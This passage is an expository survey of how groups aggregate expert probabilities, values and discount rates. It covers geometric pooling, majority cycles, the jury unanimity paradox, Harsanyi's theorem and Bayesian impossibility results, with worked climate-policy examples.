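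A government that wants to average and also be consistent can keep the original forecasts and multiply each expert's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. It needs the original forecasts because, as Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, weights that depend only on the experts' current opinions still break Bayes' rule, unless one expert gets all the weight. This remedy suits advisers better than representatives. As Yang concedes, a planner acting on behalf of Alice and Bob might find it unfair to cut Alice's influence because she forecast badly.

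### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* removes the problem without any record of past forecasts. It multiplies the experts' probabilities for each state s, using the weights as powers, and then rescales:

P(s) = c · P₁(s)^w₁ · P₂(s)^w₂ · … · Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, Experts 1 and 2 give √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for severe warming and the same for mild, which rescales to 0.5 each. The new temperature record then takes the pool to 0.80. If the experts update first, their odds are 4/9 and 36, the geometric average of the odds is √(4/9 × 36) = 4, and the pool is again 0.80.

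This works for any evidence. Updating multiplies every expert's probability for state s by the same number L(s), apart from rescaling. The pool then contains L(s) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L(s) because the weights add up to 1. So an official gains nothing by releasing the evidence early or late. Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only consistent way to pool beliefs under a much weaker unanimity condition.

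That condition has to be weaker because geometric pooling can overrule a unanimous preference between policies. Suppose we add a third state, moderate warming, and the experts' probabilities are as follows.

| | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Linear pool | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Geometric pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

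The geometric averages are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.09, and rescaling them gives moderate warming a probability of 0.5. Suppose the choice is between Hedge, which is worth 4 in every state, and a policy worth 10 if warming is moderate and nothing otherwise. Both experts value the second policy at 1.8 and prefer Hedge. Under the pooled probabilities, the second policy has an expected value of 5 and ranks above Hedge.

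The pool gives moderate warming a probability of 0.5, though neither expert suggested it was as likely as not, because each expert nearly rules out the other's favourite state and moderate warming is the only state both take seriously. That makes some sense as a compromise, but a minister would have trouble explaining to the two experts why the government had rejected the policy they both preferred. The problem can't arise with only two states, because the geometric pool then always lies between the experts' lowest and highest probabilities and so is also some weighted average of them.

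An expert whose probability is near zero has a lot of influence on the geometric pool. Suppose nine experts give severe warming a probability of 0.5 and a tenth gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.45 and the geometric pool is about 0.20. If the tenth expert gives it exactly zero, the geometric pool is zero, whatever the other nine believe.

Geometric pooling also assumes that the experts have the same information and merely interpret it differently. Dietrich and List contrast this with a panel whose members each have private evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, carry out separate studies, and both arrive at 0.9. Any average gives 0.9. But each study multiplied the odds by nine, so someone who knew both would have odds of 81:1, a probability of about 0.99. For such panels Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the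 experts' probabilities without taking roots:

P(s) = c · P₀(s) · P₁(s) · … · Pₙ(s),

where P₀ adjusts for what the experts knew in common, and is uniform in this example.

Multiplicative pooling violates the Pareto condition even with two states. Both experts value Cut at 9 and would prefer a sure 9.5, but the pool values Cut at almost 9.9 and so prefers Cut. Here it seems right to overrule the experts, because each would change sides on seeing the other's study. If they had read the same study, the same calculation would be badly wrong, because it would count the evidence twice. The government therefore has to find out where the experts' numbers came from before choosing between averaging and multiplying, which illustrates Elkin and Pettigrew's conclusion in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method suits every occasion.

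### Majority cycles

Voting requires no weights and no agreed way of combining the experts' probabilities. Each expert votes for whichever of two policies has the higher expected utility by their own reckoning. If everyone prefers f to g, f wins, so majority voting respects unanimity in every vote. Each expert is also dynamically consistent when new information arrives, and so is the majority's choice between any two policies.

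The trouble starts with three policies and three states. Policy A suits the first state best, B the second and C the third:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Each of three experts gives a different state a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. Their expected utilities are then:

| Policy | Expert 1 (State 1) | Expert 2 (State 2) | Expert 3 (State 3) |
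|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.25 | 0.75 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 5 | 9.25 |

Expert 1 ranks the policies ABC, Expert 2 BCA and Expert 3 CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, usually with voters who want different things. These three experts want the same things and disagree only about the facts.

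When a cycle exists, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the panel first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner.

A series of votes can end in a policy that every expert considers worse than the original one. Let D be a delayed version of A, worth 9, 0 and 4 in the three states. The three experts give D expected utilities of 8.3, 0.65 and 4.05, so they all prefer A. But if A is in force, the panel can vote to replace A with C, then C with B, and then B with D, each time by two votes to one. The unanimity rule allowed a similar sequence when the government treated "unranked" as permission to switch, but here a majority supports every step.

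Averaging avoids the cycle. With equal weights, the pooled probability of each state is 1/3, so A, B and C are each rated 5 and D is rated lower. The government could also keep the voters' protection against extreme opinions by comparing each policy's *median* rating, a rule Yang also discusses. The median is 5 for A, B and C, and 4.05 for D.

With two states and an odd number of experts, cycles can't happen. We can order the experts by the probability they give to severe warming, and if the middle one prefers f to g, so does everybody on at least one side. The majority therefore always agrees with the middle expert, and an extreme opinion counts for no more than a moderate one on the same side.

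This also means that a majority vote doesn't reflect how much is at stake for the minority. If three experts put the probability of severe warming at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, Wait beats Cut by two votes to one. The first two experts think Wait is better by 1 unit, and the third thinks it is worse by 9. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives 0.62, which favors Cut.

### When unanimous ballots backfire

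The panel could require a unanimous vote, rather than a majority, before it abandons the status quo, just as many juries must be unanimous to convict. This resembles the unanimity rule, but that rule compares the probabilities that experts report, while a ballot collects only a yes or a no from each voter, who may know things that the others don't.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that requiring unanimity can then increase the error it is meant to prevent. Suppose Wait is in force and the government will adopt Cut only if every panel member votes for it. This requirement is meant to stop the government from adopting Cut when warming will be mild. Each member starts at even odds, then carries out a private study that points to the true state 70% of the time. If three members vote as their own studies suggest, then when warming will be mild, the government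 adopts Cut only if all three studies are wrong, a chance of 0.3³ = 2.7%.

A member whose study points to mild warming can change the outcome only if both of the others vote for Cut, because otherwise Wait stays in force. If the others vote honestly, their two votes for Cut mean that both of their studies point to severe warming. The probability of severe warming is then 0.7, so Cut is worth 7 and Wait is worth 3, and she should vote for Cut despite her own evidence.

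If everyone reasons like this, the votes no longer reveal much. The members can't all simply vote for Cut, since a member with a "mild" study would then learn nothing from the others' votes and should go back to trusting her own study. In equilibrium, members with "mild" studies vote for Cut with a probability σ that leaves them indifferent. With n members, the condition is

0.3 · (0.7 + 0.3σ)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 · (0.3 + 0.7σ)ⁿ⁻¹.

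The left side is the chance, when warming is in fact severe, that her study points to mild warming and all the others vote for Cut. The right side is the same chance when warming is mild. The solution is σ ≈ 0.31 for three members and σ ≈ 0.81 for eleven. The next table gives the chance that the panel adopts Cut although warming is mild.

| Members | Unanimity, honest votes | Unanimity, strategic votes | Simple majority |
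|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% | 22% |
| 11 | below 0.001% | 21% | 8% |

Unanimity still prevents more of these errors than majority voting on the small panel, but fewer on the large one. On either panel, it also keeps Wait in force about half the time when warming is severe. Adding members doesn't fix this. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses "Jury Paradox" for the result that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity never falls towards zero, however large the jury. With studies that are right 70% of the time, that chance approaches about 23% as the jury grows.

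People do vote this way, at least in part. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had laboratory subjects vote in groups of three or six on which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each subject saw one ball, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without a chance to share information first. Under unanimity without deliberation, the theory predicts that subjects whose ball indicated the "innocent" jar will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were about 36% and 48%.

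So the subjects in the larger groups voted strategically, but less than the theory predicts. If everyone whose ball points to guilt votes to convict, the predicted rates imply that wrongful convictions rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, while the observed rates imply that they fall from about 17% to about 7%. The experiment supports the idea that a unanimity requirement makes people vote against their own evidence, but it gives much less support to the claim that larger groups will therefore convict more innocent people.

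The main reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer is that juries talk before they vote. If the panel members show each other their studies, they all arrive at the same probability, and since they have the same utilities, they all want the same policy. Two "severe" studies out of three would persuade all three members to vote for Cut. When members share their studies this way, it hardly matters how many votes the rules require.

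*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) gives general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, either if jurors can communicate or if a split vote leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. If a split vote leads to a mistrial, a single vote to convict can also block an acquittal, so a juror whose vote is decisive can no longer infer that everyone else favours conviction. When jurors vote honestly in these models, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

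*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules. The three rules led to significantly different outcomes when groups voted without deliberating. Deliberation reduced these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule, including in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

Even with a veto, a member whose interests conflict with the others' has a reason to hide evidence. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as doubting that unanimity encourages discussion as much as people had thought. As an easy precaution, a panel with shared utilities can collect every member's evidence and probabilities before anybody votes.

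### The rules side by side

The table assumes that the experts share the government's utilities and report their probabilities honestly.

| Rule | Ranks every pair? | Respects unanimity? | Consistent under updating? | Influence of one extreme expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | No | Yes | Yes | Can block a ranking but never reverse one |
| Worst-case rule | Yes | Yes | Only if the belief set is rectangular | Can decide the choice alone |
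| Linear pooling | Yes | Yes | Only if weights follow past forecasts | Limited by the expert's weight |
| Geometric pooling | Yes | Not always, with three or more states | Yes | Large near zero; a zero rules out a state |
| Majority voting | Yes, apart from ties, but may cycle | In each vote, but not over a series | Yes, for each pair | One vote |

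## Experts who share probabilities but not values

Suppose the members of a regional council all give severe warming a probability of 0.5 but disagree about how good the possible outcomes are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that such a group has few ways to rank policies if it wants to respect its members' agreements.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that the group and all its members maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

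U₀(f) = a₁U₁(f) + a₂U₂(f) + … + aₙUₙ(f) + b.

Requiring only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are allows negative weights. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that we can choose positive weights if the group also prefers f to g whenever at least one member does and no member prefers g to f.

With two members, we can show the reason on a graph. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are the two members' expected utilities. Two lotteries at the same point leave both members indifferent, so the group must give them the same utility, which we can picture as a height above that point. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points, and because the group also maximises expected utility, the mixture's height lies in the same proportion between their heights. The heights therefore form a flat surface,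 which means the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. Both weights are positive if the group's utility rises whenever one member gains and the other's utility stays the same. The argument relies on everyone using the same probabilities, and it generally fails when they don't.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why individual values add up by comparing two coin tosses. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In the first toss, heads gives both people their favourite fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. The value of pleasing both people must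 therefore equal the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob. An egalitarian may object to this because the second toss is certain to leave one person with a coconut while the other gets their favourite fruit.

### The missing weights and the missing scale

In the earlier example of a dispute about values, both members rated Cut and Wait at 5, but the first rated Hedge at 4 and the second rated it at 7. If the first member has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, Hedge scores 7 − 3w, which is more than 5 when w is below 2/3. The theorem requires the council to use some w but doesn't determine its value.

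Equal weights don't determine which policy ranks higher, because the result depends on each member's arbitrary utility scale. With both members on a scale from 0 to 10, equal weights give Hedge 5.5 and Cut 5. If we put the second member's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 instead, the ranking reverses, with Hedge at 2.35 and Cut at 2.75. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if comparing different people's gains, even without enough facts to support the comparison.

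The economist Amartya Sen also objected that utilities measured by lotteries may reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how much they benefit. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while 10 units for one and none for the other give about 3.2. Adding utilities therefore favours the equal division, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still find the theorem important because it links a group's attitude to inequality with its attitude to risk. A council that adds up utilities can't be cautious about risks to a person's well-being while being indifferent to how well-being is spread across people.

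### Approximate agreement and undecided members

Real governments sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, so it matters whether Harsanyi's conclusion still roughly holds when violations are small. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a government that may rate f below g even when every member rates f at least as high as g, but only by ε or less. A government meets this condition exactly when its utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. For example, if the government uses a scale from 0 to 10 and never overrules its members' unanimous preference by more than 0.4, its utility is always within 0.2 of such a sum. A government whose utilities are far from every such sum must therefore overrule all its members by a wide margin in at least one choice.

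Members may also be unsure of their own values. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each member a set of utility functions and assume that the member ranks policy f at least as high as policy g only if f has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. The ordinary Pareto condition then misses some agreements. If one member prefers Hedge to Cut and another can't decide, the condition doesn't apply, although nobody thinks Cut is at least as good as Hedge. Kurata and Nakamura add a principle, *Pareto\**, which says that the group must not consider f at least as good as g if no member does.

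Suppose both council members think Hedge's outcome could be worth anything from 4 to 7, so neither can rank Hedge against Cut. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) showed that under the ordinary condition, every utility function the group uses must be a weighted sum of functions taken from its members. The group could still use 7 alone and rank Hedge above Cut. Pareto\* rules this out because, whichever function we pick from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted sum of them. (The theorem assumes that all the members' utility functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way.) The group must therefore keep both 4 and 7, and leave Hedge and Cut unranked.

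Pareto\* stops a government from claiming more certainty than its council has. But it also stops the government from completing the council's ranking the way the worst-case rule would. A government that must choose anyway would have to present the choice as its own, not the council's.

### How much the future counts

Nordhaus and Stern's disagreement about discounting also fits Harsanyi's framework. Mongin and Pivato point out that the members in Harsanyi's theorem can be successive generations, in which case the weights act as discount factors. The theorem does not determine those weights, and economists have chosen very different ones.

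At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for δᵗ of its size, where δ = 1/(1 + r) is the *discount factor*. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is therefore worth the following today:

- at 1%, $1,000,000 / 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ $370,000;
- at 4%, $1,000,000 / 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ $19,800.

An economist who uses 1% would pay almost nineteen times as much for the same benefit as one who uses 4%.

*On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) quotes the economist Hal Varian on the dispute over Stern's climate review. Varian described it as a choice between Stern's discount rate of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 3%, and called the choice "inherently an ethical judgment". Some of the disagreement about rates is factual, though, such as how much richer future generations will be. To isolate the disagreement about values, we assume that the economists on a panel agree on what each policy yields in every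 year and differ only in their discount rates.

Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate they would use for long-term projects, and published the results in 2001. The mean was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Among 50 very distinguished economists, including several Nobel laureates, the mean was 4.09% and the standard deviation was 3.07 points, so they agreed no more than the rest. Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of more than 200 experts in 2018. The median rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. These results look much closer to agreement, partly because Drupp's team asked both which rate experts favoured and which rates they could accept.

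### What unanimity settles across discount rates

Chambers and Echenique apply the unanimity rule to a set of discount factors D. A stream of benefits x ranks at least as high as a stream y if

Σₜ δᵗxₜ ≥ Σₜ δᵗyₜ for every δ in D.

Consider a panel with rates from 1% to 4% and a project that costs $1 million now and pays off once.

| Years until the benefit | Everyone rejects it if the benefit is below | Everyone accepts it if the benefit is above |
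|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 50 | $1.6 million | $7.1 million |
| 100 | $2.7 million | $50.5 million |
| 200 | $7.3 million | $2.55 billion |

Unanimity is useful for a bridge but settles little about a policy whose benefits arrive after a century.

Some comparisons hold at every discount rate. Moving a unit of benefit from next year to this year never lowers a stream's value, because the change is worth 1 − δ. Taking two units from next year and giving one to this year and one to the year after is worth 1 − 2δ + δ² = (1 − δ)², which is also never negative. So all the economists rank the stream 6, 3, 6 at least as high as 5, 5, 5. Chambers and Echenique prove that every comparison that holds at all rates comes from combining moves of this kind, or from a limit of such combinations. If each period is a generation, this ranking is slightly uncomfortable, because 6, 3,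 6 leaves the middle generation poorer than the other two.

When only probabilities differed and there were two states, the panel could ignore everyone between the extremes. With discount rates it can't. Suppose a power station costs 1 unit now, yields 7 units in 50 years and costs 10 units to dismantle in 100 years, while a sea wall costs 1 unit now and saves 8 units in 100 years. Their present values at three rates are:

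| Project | At 1% | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | −0.44 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Sea wall | 1.96 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economist who uses a 1% discount rate rejects the power station because of the dismantling cost, and the one who uses 4% rejects it because the benefit comes so late. The economist who uses 2% approves of it. Anyone who consulted only the economists with the lowest and highest rates would wrongly report a unanimous rejection.

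### Averaging gives a rate that falls with time

If the panel wants a complete ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, it has to add up its members' discounted totals. With weights wᵢ that sum to 1, this gives

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ δᵢᵗxₜ = Σₜ (Σᵢ wᵢδᵢᵗ) xₜ,

so a benefit in year t counts for the average of the members' discount factors for that year. Two economists at 1% and 4% with equal weights produce these results:

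| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 4% | Average factor | Constant rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 2.48% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.141 | 0.374 | 1.98% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.020 | 0.195 | 1.65% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.0004 | 0.069 | 1.35% |

The rate falls towards 1% because the 4% economist gives the distant future almost no value, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% economist. Averaging the rates themselves would give 2.5% at every date, and a benefit of $1 million in 100 years would be worth about $85,000 instead of $195,000.

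Weitzman proposed averaging the factors and described economists' opinions with a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve. With the mean and standard deviation from his large survey, the rate for one further year starts at 3.96% and falls to about 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100.

Harsanyi's missing scale matters here too. In the table, equal weights mean that one unit today counts the same for both economists. We could instead make one unit *every year forever* count the same by multiplying each economist's total by 1 − δᵢ. This gives the 4% economist almost four times as much influence on today's values and makes the $1 million benefit worth about $91,000. Both methods treat the economists "equally", but the first would justify paying more than twice as much for the benefit as the second.

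Negotiation doesn't remove such arbitrary influences. Koundouri and colleagues simulated 90 people who had to agree on a discount curve and a probability model for a future loss. The agreed valuation averaged about 126 when all subgroups were similarly impatient to settle, and about 114 when some were more impatient than others.

The worst-case rule scores a stream by the lowest discounted value any expert gives it, scaled so that all the experts value a constant stream equally. If the government applies the rule to a project's costs and benefits, it rejects any project that the panel leaves unranked against doing nothing. When a project costs money now and brings benefits in a century, this cautious rule follows the economist who cares least about the distant future. If the government instead scores whole paths of welfare, the economist who discounts at 1% is the most pessimistic about any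 path that declines, and the rule may favour action.

Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* describes an axiom that separates the two methods. A government might take 4 units from the present generation to raise the next one from 4 to 8, but not to raise it from 1,004 to 1,008. The worst-case rule allows this pattern, but averaging rules it out because a unit in a given year counts the same however well off people are that year. *On Multiple Discount Rates* also derives a compromise, the worst case over a set of weightings, which resembles the rule that Crès and colleagues proposed for probabilities. The choice between these methods therefore depends partly on one's view of fairness between generations.

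### Plans that the panel will not keep

A falling rate can make a group abandon its own plans, even if it learns nothing new. Suppose that in 50 years' time the government will be able to give up 100 units to gain 200 units another 50 years later. The two economists with equal weights value this as follows:

| | Cost of 100 units | Gain of 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from today | 37.4 | 39.0 |
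| Seen from year 50 | 100 | 74.9 |

Today the panel plans to make the investment. When it averages again in year 50, it refuses, even though the economist at 1% always favours the investment and the one at 4% always opposes it.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem is general. If people who share a stream of consumption discount the future at different rates, any method that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship must be time-inconsistent. With a weighted sum, for example, time consistency requires a constant discount rate, so the factor for year t must be a single number raised to the power t. A mixture of different discount factors has that form only if one member has all the weight.

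In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the subjects who chose for a group showed a *present bias*, meaning they were less patient about immediate choices than distant ones. Fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they were simply adding up the members' utilities, so some of this inconsistency may have come from trying to be fair and not from weak self-control.

### Letting the weights change, or taking a vote

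Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the impossibility result depends on a further assumption. *Time consistency* requires that a plan that is best today remain best later. *Time invariance* requires the group to have the same preferences at every date, with plans dated relative to the present. A non-dictatorial group that respects unanimity can't satisfy both, but it can be time-consistent if its preferences depend on the date.

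In the example, the two economists start with equal weights, but their discount factors for year 50, as of today, are 0.608 and 0.141, or 81% and 19% of the total. If the panel uses those shares as weights in year 50, it values the investment's gain at 104 against a cost of 100 and keeps to the plan. To average with equal weights again in year 50, the panel would have to raise the 4% economist's weight from 19% back to 50%.

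This can be fair to the 4% economist, who cares mostly about the early years and has more influence over them in exchange for less influence later. The exchange is harder to defend if different people sit on the panel in year 50, because they never agreed to it. Those who favour 4% could reasonably ask why they have a fifth of the influence. Millner and Heal argue that time-invariant preferences are often the more problematic choice for a society. That seems right for one panel evaluating one long project, but less clear for a succession of elected governments.

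The members could also vote. In *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, Millner and Heal compare voting on consumption plans with having a planner look for efficient ones. If the group can commit itself to a plan, the planner's method is better for some members and worse for none. Any case for voting therefore applies only to groups that can't bind their successors, which include most governments.

Voting on projects one pair at a time produces cycles here too, as it did for experts with different probabilities. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of Jackson and Yariv's paper, proves that non-dictatorial voting methods give intransitive decisions in this setting. For example, of the three economists in the earlier table, those at 1% and 4% prefer building nothing to building the power station, those at 2% and 4% prefer the power station to the sea wall, and those at 1%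 and 2% prefer the sea wall to building nothing.

A vote on the discount rate avoids the cycle. If each economist prefers rates closer to their own, 2% beats any other rate, and a government that always uses 2% will be time-consistent. This doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because the panel's ranking always matches that of the economist who uses 2%, who is formally a dictator even though the others accepted the rate in a vote. At 2%, the government would choose the power station over the sea wall and building nothing, even though two of its three economists consider the power station worse than building nothing.

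## Disagreement on both probabilities and values

Members of a council can disagree about both what a policy will do and how good each result would be. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, comparing a reform with the status quo. The reform's result depends on something that will become clear only later, such as international affairs. Ann gains from the reform in state A, and Bob gains from it in state B. Suppose Ann gives state A a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives state B the same probability. The status quo is worth 0 to both in either state.

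| Utility of the reform | State A | State B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 |
| Equal average of the two | −20 | −20 | −20 at any probability |

Both politicians favour the reform, so the Pareto condition requires the council to favour it too. But if the council averages their utilities with equal weights, the reform is worth −20 in both states, and the council rejects it whatever probability it uses.

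Unequal weights don't help much. If the council's probability for state A lies between Ann's 0.8 and Bob's 0.2, it can approve the reform only by giving one of them more than five sixths of the weight. Averaging probabilities respects unanimity when members share values, and adding utilities respects it when they share probabilities, but the example shows that doing both at once can violate it.

### The impossibility theorems

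Economists and statisticians have proved several theorems of this kind, with somewhat different assumptions. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, consider a group that forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities. If all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The group then maximises expected utility, and its choices must be *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other available policy would be better for one member without being worse for another. The group can meet all these requirements only by copying one member's probabilities.

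In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a theorem for two people. It assumes that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility with some probability distribution and some utility function, but not that the group handles probabilities and utilities separately. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* restates the result. If the two people have different probabilities, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite, up to scale, then the group can satisfy the Pareto condition only if one of them is a dictator.

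Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extends the impossibility to any number of people who satisfy Savage's axioms. He takes the members' opinions as given, so the theorem doesn't depend on how the group would respond if those opinions were different. With more than two people, the theorem requires their probabilities or utilities to be *independent*, a stronger condition than disagreement. Roughly, this means that no member's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the others'.

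The conclusion depends on what is independent, and on whether the group satisfies only the Pareto condition or also the stronger condition behind Harsanyi's positive weights. Under the stronger condition, the group prefers f to g whenever at least one member does and no member prefers g.

| What is independent | Under the Pareto condition | Under the stronger condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The group has one member's utilities | All members must have the same or exactly opposite utilities, up to scale |
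| Utilities | The group has one member's probabilities | All members must have the same probabilities |
| Both | One member is a dictator | No group ranking is possible |

Even dictatorship violates the stronger condition, because the group must be indifferent whenever the dictator is. If Ann is the dictator and is indifferent between two policies, the council must be indifferent too, even if Bob prefers one of them.

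### Bets that matter to one person

The proof uses policies that affect only one member. The reform matters to both Ann and Bob, but we can make such policies from lotteries over its results. One lottery gives a 30% chance of the reform's result in state A and a 70% chance of its result in state B. It is worth 0.3 × (−70) + 0.7 × 30 = 0 to Bob, the same as the status quo, and 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−70) = −40 to Ann. We call it the bad lottery because Ann dislikes it and Bob is indifferent.

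Now compare two policies:

- *The bet*: keep the status quo in state A, and run the bad lottery in state B.
- *The draw*: whatever the state, keep the status quo with a chance of 80% and run the bad lottery with a chance of 20%.

Ann gives state B a probability of 0.2, so both policies are worth −8 to her. Both are worth 0 to Bob. Everyone is indifferent, so the council must be indifferent too. (The Pareto condition covers only strict preferences, but we can make one policy slightly better for both people, apply the condition, and then let the improvement shrink to nothing.)

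By Harsanyi's theorem, the council's utility for sure outcomes and for lotteries with known odds is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. If Ann's weight is a, the bet is worth −40a × P(B) to the council and the draw is worth −40a × 0.2, where P(B) is the council's probability for state B. These two values must be equal, so if a isn't zero, P(B) must be 0.2, which is Ann's probability.

The same argument works for Bob, using a lottery with a 70% chance of the reform's result in state A. If Bob has any weight, the council's probability for state B must be 0.8. Since it can't be both 0.2 and 0.8, either Ann or Bob gets no weight, and the other supplies all the council's utilities and probabilities.

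Mongin's algebra covers any number of members. Write aᵢ for member i's weight, and choose the zero points so that the constants vanish. Policies with the same outcome in every state give the first equation below, and policies that differ only in state s give the second:

u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ,

p₀(s)u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ.

Multiplying the first by p₀(s) and subtracting the second gives

Σᵢ aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)]uᵢ = 0.

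If the utilities are independent, this sum can be zero only if every term is zero. Each member therefore either has no weight or gives every state the same probability as the group.

The proof requires only two kinds of agreement: on options that don't depend on the state, and on bets that matter to only one person. Nakamura calls respect for the second kind *Liberalism*, and says such a bet might concern the colour of somebody's shirt. A council therefore can't escape the impossibility just by ignoring agreements like the one on the reform, where both people have something at stake. If it still maximises expected utility and gives both people weight, it will also overrule some agreements on bets that matter to only one of them.

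### When larger councils escape

Mongin's independence conditions rule out some councils that could reach a compromise. Suppose two new members join the council: Carol, who has Ann's values and Bob's probabilities, and Dan, who has Bob's values and Ann's probabilities. Carol and Dan each give the reform an expected utility of −50, so the council no longer agrees on it. The council can give both states a probability of 0.5 and average the utilities. The reform is then worth −20, which is also the average of the four members' expected utilities (10, 10, −50 and −50). This equality holds for every policy, so the council never overrules a unanimous preference.

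Some average of Ann's and Carol's probabilities only has to equal some average of Bob's and Dan's. The council can then use that common probability and give each camp's utilities the total weight of its members. No common probability exists if everyone who shares Ann's values thinks state A likely and everyone who shares Bob's thinks it unlikely. Councils are therefore most likely to face the impossibility when members' opinions about facts follow their political values.

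### How far imprecise beliefs help

A single member may also find several distributions plausible, so Danan and colleagues give every member and the group a Bewley preference with its own belief set. They also assume that for each member there are two outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The group then respects all its members' agreements exactly when, for some weights θᵢ that are not all zero and none of them negative,

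u₀ = Σᵢ θᵢuᵢ + constant, and P₀ lies inside Pᵢ for every member i with θᵢ > 0.

The group's belief set must therefore lie inside the overlap of the belief sets of everyone who has weight. In the paper's example, the French government thinks a European climate policy leaves a 10% to 50% chance of warming reaching 4°C, and the British government puts the chance at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission wants to respect what both governments agree on, it has to use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

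Probabilities in the overlap, such as 45%, are safe because if both governments rate f at least as high as g under every probability they find plausible, they do so at 45%. Any weighted sum of their expected utilities at 45% then also ranks f at least as high as g. Probabilities outside the overlap are unsafe because of one-person bets. If the Commission used 30%, for example, it would overrule Britain on some bet that France doesn't care about.

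Ann favours the reform only if state A has a probability above 0.7, and Bob only if it has a probability below 0.3, so no single distribution leads both to favour it. If their belief sets share even one distribution, they therefore can't both prefer the reform under every distribution they consider.

Danan and colleagues point out that overlapping beliefs can arise naturally, for instance when members have different but compatible evidence. If France's range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight.

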